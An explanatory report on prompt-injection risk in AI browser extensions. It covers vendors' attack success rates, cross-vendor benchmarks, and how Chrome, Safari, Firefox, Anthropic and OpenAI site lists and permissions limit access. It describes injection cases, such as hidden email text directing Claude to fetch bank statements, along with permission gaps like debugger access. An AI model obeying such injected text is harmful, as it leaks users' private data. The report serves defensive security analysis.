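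In tests on realistic copies of a shopping site and a programming site, Prismata reduced the success rate of pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, it lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%. This is a small loss for an assistant that clicks through a shop, but the method suits summaries less well, because an assistant asked what customers think of a product has to read the reviews.

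### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic has published more figures on browser attacks than its main competitors. The first tests, in August 2025, used 123 cases covering 29 scenarios. Anthropic ran them all in an autonomous mode, in which Claude worked without asking for most approvals. New safeguards reduced the attack success rate, the share of attacks that made the system do what the attacker wanted, from 23.6% to 11.2%.

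In November 2025, Anthropic switched to an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the original trial and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic wrote that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk.

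Its help page later gave a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, again in a test that combined techniques known to be effective. VentureBeat, citing that model's May 2026 system card, reported that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

| Published | Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Trial version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
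| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | 129 browser environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 2026 | Known techniques in combination | Opus 4.8 | Not given | Below 0.08% |
| 2026 | Newer attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

Comparing the two figures within a row is more reliable than comparing figures down the last column, because both figures in a row come from the same test. The last column's drop from 11.2% to zero therefore doesn't mean that the risk fell by that much. In every test with both figures, safeguards outside the model blocked at least half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and in the most recent of these tests they blocked nearly all of them.

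The rows differ in what Anthropic counted. For Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 environments, or 9%. The 9% figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

When the attack success rate on its original test was 0% for newer models even without safeguards, Anthropic replaced the test with one using stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 17.6% without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025. On the old test, those safeguards had stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and its grading method between the two sets of results, but the size of the difference suggests that the classifiers had learned to catch familiar attacks and missed many new ones.

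A coding test shows even more clearly how much attack success rates depend on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, and the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without probes and 18.21% with them. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used to measure success. Results may differ in browser tests, but this one is a good reason not to treat a low score as a fixed property of a model.

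The latest browser test, in September 2026, used environments that Anthropic had kept out of training and attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the full safeguards. Without them, attacks succeeded 29 times, including 21 in sessions that had switched to an older Claude model. Anthropic makes this switch when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests is triggered, so a safeguard against one kind of misuse can result in a more easily hijacked model reading the page.

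Zero successes in 110 environments is a strong result, but it doesn't prove immunity. By a standard statistical rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar environments, and the result provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

### GPT and Gemini

The best comparison of different companies' models is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models. The 37 scenarios cover coding, using software tools and controlling a computer through its screen, but not browser extensions specifically.

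In the September 2026 results, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest competitor. Most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these figures, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Claude had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other models may have had some, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate Claude's relative resistance.

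*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces July results in which prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. By September, Opus 5's rate on the benchmark had risen to 4.8%. The reported results then included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and some requests went to an older model.

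OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update from October, includes a section on prompt injection. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones, which reach the model through outside content. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. The tests differ, so this rate isn't directly comparable to Fable 5.1's 2.64%. For the earlier GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had reported only on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to services such as email.

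The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one whose attacks have succeeded against the Carbon version of Gemini 4. This implies that the model has done well on other benchmarks, although PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its own test as the hardest. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, so it too is only indirect evidence about reading web pages.

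### Is any failure rate acceptable?

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison rejected the idea of such extensions as soon as Anthropic announced its trial. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), he called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and could not imagine that releasing such a product without completely reliable protection would be wise. He praised Anthropic's openness about the risks, but thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good security decisions.

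Rare failures matter more when an attacker can exploit them. If a program loses a file by chance once in a thousand uses, its users can plan for that. An attacker can look for the one case in a thousand that fails and use it repeatedly. A 99% success rate would therefore be excellent for transcribing speech but may be poor for protecting a bank account.

Defenders of these products can reply that no single safeguard has to be perfect. The model may refuse the instruction, a classifier may catch it, or a check on the action may stop it, and the user's permissions limit what an attack can do if it gets through. Defenders can also point out that people fall for phishing but still use email. Anthropic says it reviewed the few attacks that got past its newest safeguards and found only low-severity cases. Severity matters because a success rate counts a misplaced click the same as a stolen password.

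The numbers supporting Anthropic's reply have become much stronger since 2025. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny describing Opus 5 as very hard to inject successfully. Anthropic also lets Claude approve actions it assesses as safe, which shifts much of the burden of deciding what is safe from users to classifiers. That partly answers Willison's concern about users' judgement, but it makes classifier mistakes more serious.

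Defenses against prompt injection still don't meet Willison's demand for complete reliability. The Decoder reported a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but noted that OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Zenity demonstrated an attack on the Claude extension a couple of weeks later.

Whether complete reliability is the right standard depends on the stakes. A small chance of a distorted summary is tolerable for someone reading public news in a browser with no logged-in accounts, but the same chance is much harder to accept when the assistant can read a company's email and send messages in an employee's name. In line with this, Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or access work accounts that contain sensitive company data.

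## Restricting an extension to certain sites

A site restriction specifies which sites an extension may or may not use, so that software enforces vendors' advice to avoid sensitive sites.

An allowlist limits the extension to the listed sites, while a blocklist lets it use any site except those listed. A category block is a blocklist organised by type of site, such as gambling or adult content. Whoever maintains the category, often the vendor, decides which addresses belong in it.

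### Who enforces the rule

An administrator, who manages software for a company or school, may type a list of sites into a settings page, but the browser or the vendor's software has to enforce it.

Chrome compares a page's address with the extension's permissions before injecting a content script or giving the extension a cookie. The extension can't skip this check because Chrome runs it.

A rule in the extension's own code is weaker than a restriction that Chrome enforces. Suppose the extension checks each page's address against a list of banks and skips any match. Chrome doesn't enforce that list, so the extension still has permission to read every bank's site. An intruder who gains control of the extension's updates can ship a version that removes the check or empties the list, and Chrome will let it read the bank pages.

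A site restriction can limit what a prompt injection does, but only if the extension's code enforces it. Injected text can change the model's requests but not the extension's code. If the extension checks every request against its site list, a request to open a prohibited bank site fails however the injected text is worded. If the vendor only instructs the model to avoid banks, injected text may override that instruction.

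The vendor's server can also reject pages from blocked sites. This keeps the pages from reaching the model, but they have already left the browser. The check relies on the address the extension reports, and a compromised extension could send the pages to a different server.

### Chrome's per-site setting

Since version 70, Chrome has let users decide where each extension runs. Google's *User controls for host permissions* lists the choices as "all sites", "specific sites" and "on click", which limits the extension to pages where the user has just clicked its icon. The "all sites" setting gives the extension automatic access to every site its developer requested, which for many AI extensions means the whole web.

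Despite its name, the "specific sites" setting limits only automatic access. The extension runs automatically on the sites the user has chosen, but clicking its icon still gives it temporary access to any other site it requested. The setting therefore stops the extension from collecting a statement in the background from a bank site not on the list, but not if the user clicks the icon while the statement is open.

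Within those limits, Chrome holds back the extension's content scripts on unlisted sites and marks its icon to show that the extension is requesting access. If the extension's worker tries to read a cookie or fetch data from an unlisted site, the attempt fails as though the developer had never requested access to that site. An extension restricted to a news site therefore can't quietly download the user's Gmail, which is the risk Palant described.

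Chromium's developers have also built a blocklist that applies to many extensions at once, but it takes effect only when a feature switch is on. The tests in Chromium (2022) use extensions that have permission for every site. One tries to inject a script into a blocked site, another runs a content script that would change the page's title, and a third tries to fetch a file from the site. All three fail with the switch on and succeed with it off. Separate tests are useful because different parts of the browser handle these requests, and an extension could still reach the site through any part that ignored the block.

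Chromium's *[Extensions] Set user host restrictions in the network layer* ranks a user's block above an administrator's permission, because an administrator's "allowed" entry permits extensions to run on a site but doesn't require it. But user blocks don't apply to extensions that an administrator installed, so an employee couldn't use this blocklist to keep a company-installed assistant out of their personal webmail.

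### Extensions with the debugging permission

Chromium's documents and code indicate that the user's site setting does not extend to the `debugger` permission, which Claude in Chrome uses to click, type and take screenshots.

Google says the setting affects content scripts and functions that depend on host permissions, such as reading cookies, injecting scripts and making cross-origin requests. Google doesn't list debugging, which needs no host permission.

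This separation goes back at least to 2014. Chromium's *Have the Debugger extension api check that it has access* records the review of a patch that originally made Chrome check an extension's access to a tab before letting it attach the debugger. A reviewer objected that this would break existing extensions, which had never needed host permissions to use the debugger. The developer replaced it with a narrower check for pages that Chrome closes to ordinary extensions, such as its own settings pages. The reviewer still disliked having one interface follow different permission rules from the rest of Chrome.

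Chromium's later tests are consistent with this account. Chromium (2012) includes an extension that has the `debugger` permission but no host permissions. The extension can attach to ordinary blank tabs, but not to another extension's pages.

The permission code in Chromium (2013, since updated) still separates the two checks. One function checks whether a page is closed to extensions in general, and another checks whether the user has blocked the site or withheld access to it. The 2014 patch made the debugger use the first check. The security researcher ndevtk (2025) likewise writes that the `debugger` permission implies access to all addresses.

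If a user sets Claude in Chrome to "specific sites", Chrome should therefore stop it from using its `scripting` permission to read page text elsewhere, but not from using the debugger to take screenshots or click. To block those actions on other sites, the user depends on Anthropic's controls. This weakens an extension's main advantage over an AI browser, which is that the user can narrow its access without the vendor's help.

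The `pageCapture` permission, which lets an extension save a whole page as a single file, creates a similar gap. For ordinary web pages, Chromium's code requires only this permission and does not check the user's site setting.

Chromium's developers state in their security FAQ that an extension's ability to reach site data without listing any hosts is, in most cases, not a security bug. Chrome notifies users by displaying a bar in its windows while an extension is debugging a tab. In Chromium's tests, closing the bar detached the extension from every tab, but the extension could then attach again.

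### Administrators' rules in Chrome

An administrator's block is also meant to restrict the debugger. ndevtk writes that the debugging interface should not bypass company policy, and earned a $3,000 reward for reporting a flaw that let an extension with the debugger permission read cookies from a blocked site. Bypassing a company's blocklist through the debugger therefore counts as a security bug, but Chrome appears to allow the debugger to bypass a user's site setting by design.

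Google's *Prevent Chrome extensions from altering webpages* explains how administrators set these rules. They can enter up to 100 addresses as blocked or allowed hosts, for all extensions or for a particular one. On a blocked host, Chrome prevents extensions from injecting scripts, accessing cookies and modifying web requests. An extension that can't inject scripts also loses its usual way of reading pages. One of Google's examples is a company that wants to stop extensions from stealing code it keeps on another firm's website.

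An administrator can create an allowlist for one AI extension by blocking `*://*`, which matches every address, and then adding the permitted sites as allowed hosts. Google suggests this method for limiting Google Translate to chosen websites.

The pattern `http://*.example.com` covers the site and all its subdomains, but only over unencrypted HTTP. Since most sites now use HTTPS, an administrator who blocks that pattern may block almost nothing. Starting the pattern with `*://` covers both HTTP and HTTPS.

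Browser enforcement can also have bugs. Aqua Security lists a medium-severity flaw in Chrome before version 148 that let a malicious extension bypass navigation restrictions. Even so, Chrome's restrictions are harder to bypass than the extension's own, because an intruder who already controls the extension can remove its restrictions with a small edit but needs a flaw in Chrome to get around the browser's.

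### Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer site lists to organisations. Each company's own software applies its lists, so the lists can cover things Chrome doesn't treat as host access, but they depend on that software working as intended.

Anthropic lets owners of Team and Enterprise accounts set an allowlist and a blocklist, which apply to both Claude in Chrome and the browser built into its desktop app. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it as the organisation becomes comfortable with how the extension behaves.

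These lists belong to the organisation's Claude account, so an employee could presumably avoid them by signing in to the extension with a personal account. Anthropic provides a Chrome policy that limits which organisation the extension can be used with. Without this policy, the lists may restrict only employees who sign in with their work account.

Anthropic also blocks some categories of sites itself. When it began its trial in August 2025, it blocked Claude from financial sites as well as adult and pirated content. By 2026, it still blocked adult sites and known sources of pirated content, but Claude asked for permission before accessing financial sites. This lets people use Claude for tasks such as checking whether a bill has been paid, but it protects them less than a block because a hurried or misled user may approve the request. Anthropic acknowledges that its categories are probably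 incomplete and asks users to report sites it has missed.

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a more detailed system. The administrator sets the default for all sites to Allow or Block and then adds rules by origin. Each rule has separate settings for access to the site, uploads, downloads and use of the debugging interface. A company could, for example, let the assistant read a supplier's website but not upload files to it. Users can approve actions within these rules but can't override them.

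OpenAI and Google resolve conflicts between site rules in opposite ways. If two of OpenAI's rules match, Block takes precedence, while in Chrome an allowed host overrides a blocked one. If an administrator allows every subdomain of `example.com` but blocks `payroll.example.com`, OpenAI's software keeps the assistant off the payroll site, but Chrome lets the extension in. If the administrator instead blocks every subdomain and allows `wiki.example.com`, Chrome lets the extension access the wiki, but OpenAI's rules still block the assistant. To allow only the wiki in OpenAI's system, the administrator can set the default to Block and add a single Allow rule for the wiki, because a specific rule overrides the default.

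Administrators can also apply OpenAI's policies to selected groups, which creates another opportunity for mistakes. The software processes policies from top to bottom, and an administrator can set it to stop after a particular policy matches. A policy written to give the finance team access to an extra site could then cause the software to skip the company-wide restrictions below it. OpenAI lets administrators preview the result for an affected user.

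### Reading, acting and navigating

Blocking a site can stop an extension from reading it, acting on it or navigating to it, but one control may not do all three. A block on reading keeps the extension from collecting the site's text or taking screenshots of it. A block on acting keeps the extension from clicking, typing or submitting forms there. A block on navigation keeps the extension from opening the site's address.

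Navigation may seem the least important, but an injected instruction can leak data just by having the assistant open an address that contains it.

| Control | Reading | Acting | Navigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's "specific sites" | Blocked until a click, except through debugging or page capture | Blocked until a click, except through debugging | Not blocked |
| Chrome's blocked hosts | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
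| Anthropic's organisation lists | Claude's tools disabled | Blocked | Blocked for Claude |
| OpenAI's site rules | Blocked when site access is set to Block | Blocked, with separate rules for uploads and downloads | Blocked when site access is set to Block |

Chrome's host permissions don't cover navigation, so an extension can open a tab at any ordinary web address, even one it has no permission to read. An organisation therefore needs the vendor's rules, or a network filter that applies to everyone, to control where an assistant can send data in web addresses.

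Anthropic's lists restrict Claude, not the user. If someone types a blocked address into the desktop app's built-in browser, the page still loads, but a banner appears and Claude's tools stop working on that page.

A site rule may also leave other routes to the same data open. Claude's side-panel sessions can use connectors, and if one links to a company's mail system, blocking the webmail site doesn't necessarily stop Claude from reading the mail. When an extension sends only a page's address and the vendor's server fetches the page, as with Perplexity's extension in the 2025 audit, the browser's block on reading that page doesn't stop the server from fetching it.

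### Where a site is a poor unit of trust

A site restriction assumes that everything on a site deserves about the same level of trust. Many ordinary sites don't fit this assumption.

Webmail and shared documents are the most important examples of approved sites that can contain untrusted content. A company may trust its email provider, but anyone can email its employees. Anthropic describes a to-do list or email with invisible text that instructs Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in the document. If the allowlist includes the documents site but not the bank, the instruction reaches the model, but Claude can't fetch the statements. The allowlist doesn't protect the user's other documents, and an attacker with access to the shared document can collect whatever Claude pastes there. Injection and leakage can therefore both happen within an approved site.

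Anthropic advises new users to avoid sites with user-generated content from unknown sources. Taken literally, this would rule out shopping sites with reviews and most inboxes.

Embedded frames create a similar problem on a single page. An approved news site may display an advertisement, a comment section or a video player from another origin. When Chrome injects scripts, it can check each frame's address separately. But a screenshot includes everything visible, and the debugging interface can reach frames inside the page. Whenever the assistant reads a hostile frame in either of these ways, it is exposed to any prompt injection the frame contains.

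Content from a blocked site can also leak if an approved page displays that site in a frame. An extension could place a blocked site inside another page and take a screenshot of that page. Chromium's developers acknowledge this in a comment on their screenshot code, where they call the block on capturing sites an administrator has blocked "better than nothing". Websites can refuse to appear in other sites' frames, and banks and email services commonly do, so leakage through frames is probably less common than injection from advertisements or comments.

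Wildcards shorten a site list but make it harder to tell which sites the list covers. In Google's syntax, `http://*.example.com` also matches `t.t.example.com`, two levels down. An administrator who allows all of a company's subdomains may be thinking of the wiki and the calendar, but the pattern also includes the payroll system, a public customer forum and any unmaintained test servers. Payroll data can then leak to the extension's vendor, and a forum post can contain a prompt injection.

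A wildcard at the end of an address is even riskier. Google's pattern `http://example.*` matches both `example.com` and `example.ly`, which may belong to different people. This is useful on a blocklist, where it catches variants of an unwanted site, but on an allowlist it may let an outsider get a trusted address by buying a matching domain name.

Whether a site restriction works on redirects depends on when the software checks the address. A link may point to an approved site that immediately forwards the browser to an unapproved one. If the extension checks only the link, it will read the final page under the approved site's permission, and the restriction won't prevent injection or leakage.

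Checking the page that actually loads is safer. In *FYI*, Cronin (2020) announced for Chrome's extensions team that when an extension attaches the debugger, Chrome now checks the last committed address, which is the address of the page the tab has loaded. Previously it checked the visible address, which is a less reliable guide to the tab's contents. This kind of check can keep the assistant from reading a blocked page after a redirect, which stops injection from that page. It can't stop data from leaking through the address, because the destination's server has already received whatever the address contained.

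Some companies host many customers under one address, for example with one customer's pages at `host.example/alice` and another's at `host.example/mallory`. Both have the same origin, so a rule based on origin must allow or block them together. For the same reason, Chromium can't block an extension on `google.com/maps` while allowing it on `google.com/search`, an example given in its code.

If a company allows a shared host because its supplier, Alice, has pages there, an attacker, Mallory, can use her own pages on that host to inject instructions into the assistant. Mallory can also receive stolen data, for instance through a form on the same host, without the assistant visiting an unlisted site. Giving each customer a separate subdomain prevents this, as long as the administrator lists Alice's subdomain and not a wildcard.

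A sensitive page on an ordinary site mainly creates a risk of leakage. A supermarket page can reveal that the user is ordering medicine, and a search page can reveal a symptom they typed in, but neither site is likely to appear on a blocklist or in a medical category. An order page written entirely by the retailer carries little risk of prompt injection, but the extension can still send its contents to the extension's vendor. Chrome's host patterns and OpenAI's origin rules cannot treat the order page differently from the rest of the shop's site.

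### Allowlists or blocklists

The strongest reason to prefer an allowlist is that nobody can list every dangerous site. An allowlist excludes even an address that an attacker registered today, which no blocklist would include yet. This matters both for pages that might contain injections and for sites where an attacker might send stolen data.

Saltzer and Schroeder's point about refusing access by default applies here too. An employee will complain if the administrator forgets to allow the expenses system, but probably not if the administrator forgets to block it. Chrome's limit of 100 addresses also suits an allowlist better than a blocklist, since 100 may cover one team's tools but not all the banks, clinics and email services its members might visit.

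In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's HIPAA settings, the Claude extension is off by default. Even after an owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default. Anthropic still recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data, so it doesn't treat the allowlist as sufficient protection.

Blocklists are useful for protecting an organisation's most sensitive data, because the organisation usually knows where that data is. The list may be short: payroll, personnel files and the system that controls user accounts. Blocking those sites prevents much of the worst leakage while leaving the rest of the web available. If the organisation's allowlist uses a broad wildcard, a few blocks can also exclude sites the wildcard shouldn't cover, provided that the software gives blocks precedence.

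An allowlist hinders an assistant that updates records in two company systems only a little, but it hinders one that does research or compares prices much more, because useful pages may be on any site. If a hypothetical list includes 95% of the sites employees need, a task that needs one site can use it 95% of the time. For a task that needs eight sites, all eight will be available only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), assuming each is equally likely to be listed, independently of the others. In practice, sites that people use together may also be listed together, so the loss could be smaller, but it still grows with the number of sites a task requires.

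People then look for ways around the list. They may copy text from a blocked page into a chat, use another assistant, or ask the administrator for a wildcard entry. A list for each task could be much shorter than one for a whole job, but someone would have to choose it each time. Organisations that follow Anthropic's advice to start small and expand also need to remove old entries, because employees will ask for missing sites but have little reason to report ones they no longer use.

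## Access that is off by default, granted on a click, or paused

A site list does not limit access by time. If an employee needs an assistant on a supplier's website for ten minutes a week, an allowlist entry lets the assistant use that website all week. Browsers and vendors therefore also offer controls over when an extension has access and for how long.

Under default-off access, an extension can't read any page, even after installation, until the user or an administrator grants access. The user can do this by clicking the extension, which lets it read the page they have open. An expiring grant ends on its own, for instance after a day or when the tab closes, while a standing grant lasts until someone revokes it.

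Pausing an extension temporarily withdraws its access but keeps it installed, along with its settings and earlier grants. Revoking a grant means the extension must request access to the site again. Removing the extension deletes it from the browser but doesn't delete data the vendor has already received.

### Chrome's activeTab permission

A developer can request `activeTab` in the manifest instead of permission for every site. Google defines it as temporary access to the current tab, which begins when the user invokes the extension. The user can do this by clicking its toolbar icon, choosing it from the right-click menu, pressing its keyboard shortcut or accepting its suggestion in the address bar. Chrome shows no warning about `activeTab` at installation.

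Google's list of gestures that grant access doesn't include clicks inside an extension's own side panel. Suppose a user leaves the panel open while moving from a news site to a shop. Under Google's rules, clicking the panel's "Summarise" button doesn't give the extension access to the shop's page, so the user has to click the toolbar icon again or press the shortcut.

While the grant lasts, the extension can inject scripts and style sheets into the tab if it also has the `scripting` permission. It can also read the tab's address, title and icon, and intercept the tab's network requests to the main page's origin. The grant covers embedded frames only if they share that origin. The Firefox developer zombie adopted this rule in *Make activeTab target sameOriginWithTop iframes in MV3* because Chrome and Safari already followed it. An extension that relies on `activeTab` therefore can't inject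 a script into an embedded advertisement from another company's server.

Access ends when the user closes the tab or goes to a different origin, a rule that Google dates to Chrome 72. In Google's example, an extension invoked on `https://example.com` keeps its access when the user moves to `https://example.com/foo` but loses it when the user moves to `https://chromium.org`.

Firefox is stricter. In *Can't execute script having activeTab permission after page reload*, maximtop complained that reloading a page in Firefox ends the activeTab grant, so the user has to click again. Mozilla had closed an earlier report of this because it considered the behaviour expected.

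Chrome's rule allows more access than the phrase "current tab" suggests, because one origin can hold a lot of data. Many people keep webmail open all day. If they click the extension once to summarise a message, it can also read every other message they open in that tab until they close the tab or leave the site. The content script can also send the mail site any request the page could, so it could fetch messages the user never opened. `activeTab` limits when and where an extension can read, but within the site the user still depends on the vendor to collect only what the task needs.

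Granting access on a click protects better than a standing grant against an intruder who takes over an extension. In Google's example of a tool that saves clippings from web pages, an intruder gets access to every site at once if the tool has permission for all of them, but with `activeTab` has to wait for the user to invoke the extension. Under the invented reading rates used earlier, the user opens about 137 pages a day and asks for help with seven. An intruder who controlled the extension for one day could read all 137 with a standing grant, but with `activeTab` only the seven and whatever else was within reach on those sites. If the intruder shipped an update that requested every site, Chrome would disable it until the user accepted the new warning.

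### Setting a broad extension to "on click"

Users can limit an extension's access themselves, though few can choose which permissions its developer requests. Google says that an extension set to "on click" in Chrome essentially behaves as though it used `activeTab`, even if its manifest requests access to every site. According to Google's *Install and manage extensions*, the user has to select the extension again after closing the tab or window. Microsoft describes the same option in Edge.

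Under Chrome's on-click setting, a content script that normally runs once the page has loaded can start as soon as the user clicks. If the script is meant to run earlier, or if the extension needs to intercept the page's network traffic, Chrome asks the user to refresh the page first. When the extension's worker tries to contact another site and fails, the request doesn't belong to a tab, so Chrome doesn't mark the icon to show that the extension needs access, and the user may see only that the assistant has stopped working.

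The setting probably doesn't restrict Claude in Chrome's access to the debugging interface. OpenAI's Chrome extension probably has the same gap, since OpenAI lists access to the page debugger among the permissions the extension may request at installation.

### What Chrome, Safari and Firefox allow at installation

Google once planned to change Chrome's default for extensions' site access from "on all sites" to "on click". Simeon Vincent of Google's extensions team described the plan when the developer Carothers (2021) asked, in *MV3 broad host permissions question*, how an extension could request sites only as it needed them. Vincent called this rethinking of site access one of the main reasons for Manifest V3, the current version of the extension format. Manifest V3 arrived without the new default because work on the user interface had taken longer than expected.

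Three years later, in *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* (2024), Google assured developers that Chrome would continue to grant extensions access at installation to all the sites they requested. The new menu shows which extensions can run on the current page and lets the user change their access or stop all extensions on the site. Google presented the menu as a way to help people find existing settings.

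The menu also lets an extension ask for access to a page where the user has withheld it. Choosing "Allow" in the menu gives the extension ongoing access to that site, so someone who wanted help with one page may grant more access than they intended. In *"extensions-menu-access-control" allow to disable one extension on one website*, Tassinari (August 2025) still had to turn on an experimental setting to get the menu, and then couldn't find a way to disable a single extension on a single site.

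Safari comes closest to default-off access. According to Apple's *Managing Safari web extension permissions*, Safari puts a badge beside an extension's toolbar button when the user visits a page they haven't given the extension access to. On a Mac, the user can click the button to refuse access or grant it for a single use, for the day or for all websites. They can later set individual sites to Ask, Allow or Deny. For Safari app extensions, a separate type of add-on, Apple's *Adjusting website access permissions* lists options to allow access for 24 hours on the current site, always on that site, or always on every site.

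Since Safari 17, an extension's access to a site has applied in all of the user's profiles and in private browsing. If the user allows an extension on a clinic's website in one profile, it can read that website in the others. This weakens the common advice to keep sensitive accounts in a separate browser profile.

Firefox tried default-off access for Manifest V3 extensions and then abandoned it. Users could install an extension without seeing which sites it wanted, and it then had access to none of them. In *WebExtension MV3 manifest.json*, feedbro.reader reported that an extension that needed two OpenAI addresses didn't work at all after installation. Another developer explained in *Manifest V3 Updates*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, that the only sign of a problem was a tiny blue dot on the add-ons button. Even users who noticed it couldn't tell whether clicking would grant access once or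 permanently. As a result, the developer had stayed with the older extension format.

In June 2024, Firefox 127 began asking users to grant an extension access to the sites it requests when they install it. Mozilla's *Manifest V3 Updates* (2024) described the previous arrangement as a major hurdle, based on feedback from users and developers. Users can revoke the access later. Mozilla's *host_permissions* notes that when an update requests more sites, Firefox doesn't show users the new request.

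Firefox has tightened its limits on extensions' access to files on the user's own computer. Permission for every website used to include local files opened in the browser. Mozilla's *Firefox 153 WebExtensions API updates* (2026) announced a separate permission for these files, off by default for every extension, including those already installed. A new default protects far more people if it also applies to extensions they already have, but Chrome let existing extensions keep their access when it introduced per-site settings.

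### How long a grant lasts

AI vendors add their own permissions to the browser's. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* distinguishes permission for a single action from permission for all actions on a site. In the extension's older side panel, the user can also approve a plan for one task that names the sites Claude will use.

OpenAI lets administrators choose whether an ordinary approval lasts for one turn (the assistant's work in response to one message) or one thread (the whole conversation). Members can also save an "Always allow" approval for a site unless the administrator prevents it.

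| Software | Grants that expire | Standing grants |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, on a click | Until the tab closes or moves to another origin | One site or all requested sites |
| Firefox, `activeTab` | Until the page reloads or the user leaves it | Sites granted at installation or later |
| Safari web extensions | One use or one day | One site or all sites |
| Claude in Chrome | One action or one approved plan | One site |
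| OpenAI's Chrome extension | One turn or one conversation | One site or all sites |

Of these, only Safari's one-day grant expires after a fixed time. An assistant can go through dozens of pages in a single turn. A conversation can stay open for weeks, and a user who returns to it may have forgotten which sites they approved. Limits based on turns or conversations suit the assistant's work better than time limits because a task doesn't lose access halfway through, but they make it harder for the user to know when access will end.

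Chrome's permission also stays in place when a vendor's own grant expires. Codex should ask again when approval for a conversation ends, but OpenAI's extension keeps Chrome's permission to access every website, so the expiry does little to stop an intruder who can rewrite the extension.

Revoking approval is also different from blocking a site. In Claude's extension settings, the user can see which sites have standing approval and revoke it for each one. If the user removes a site from the allowlist in OpenAI's settings, Codex asks again before using it. To keep the assistant off that site for good, the user also has to add it to the blocklist, because a hurried click on a later prompt could restore access.

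### Anthropic's defaults for organisations

A vendor's default determines whether a company's employees can use an extension at all. Anthropic turns Claude in Chrome on by default for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless the organisation has already disabled it. An older Anthropic guide listed the extension as off by default for Enterprise, so administrators who relied on that guide should check their settings.

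"On" here means that employees may use the extension once someone installs it in their browsers, not that Claude starts reading their pages. An owner can turn the extension off for the whole organisation with one switch, and Enterprise organisations that use custom roles can withhold it from particular groups.

Under Anthropic's HIPAA settings, described earlier, a hospital has to decide to turn the extension on and to let it open sites before Claude can read a page. A law firm on an ordinary Team plan doesn't have to make either decision, although its files may be just as confidential.

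### A pause through one day

Suppose a user has given an AI extension permission for every site. They ask it to summarise an email thread, then turn it off on Chrome's extensions page before logging in to a clinic's portal to read their test results. Afterwards, they turn it back on to compare kettle prices.

Pausing the extension does what the user most wanted. While it is off, it can't collect the test results, and a hostile message in the portal can't reach the model through it.

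But the pause doesn't affect the email thread, which the vendor received at nine and may still hold in a saved session or in the assistant's memory.

If the clinic portal is still open in another tab when the user resumes the extension at noon, the extension regains access to that tab along with all the others. Anthropic suggests using Claude's side panel to summarise or compare the user's open tabs, so a careless request about kettles could bring in the test results. The user can avoid this by closing the portal before resuming.

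The order matters less if the extension uses `activeTab`. It would never have access to the portal, because the user didn't click the extension there, but it might still have access to the mail tab from nine o'clock.

Pausing an extension on one site doesn't stop it from working on others. OpenAI's store listing for its *ChatGPT* extension advertises that the extension can work in the background while the user browses. If the user paused such an extension only on the clinic's site, a task could still be going through the inbox two hours after it began.

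### Work that continues outside the extension

Turning off an extension in Chrome doesn't necessarily stop the assistant behind it. A task's schedule may be stored in the user's account, where Chrome can't cancel it. Without the extension, the task can't use the user's Chrome tabs, but it may be able to use something else.

Anthropic's desktop app includes a separate browser, which some users have alongside the Chrome extension. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a task needs a browser and the preferred one isn't available, Claude tells the user that browser is offline and continues with the other. It asks first only if the user had named a specific browser. Someone who turned off the Chrome extension to keep Claude away from their accounts could therefore find Claude working in the desktop app's browser.

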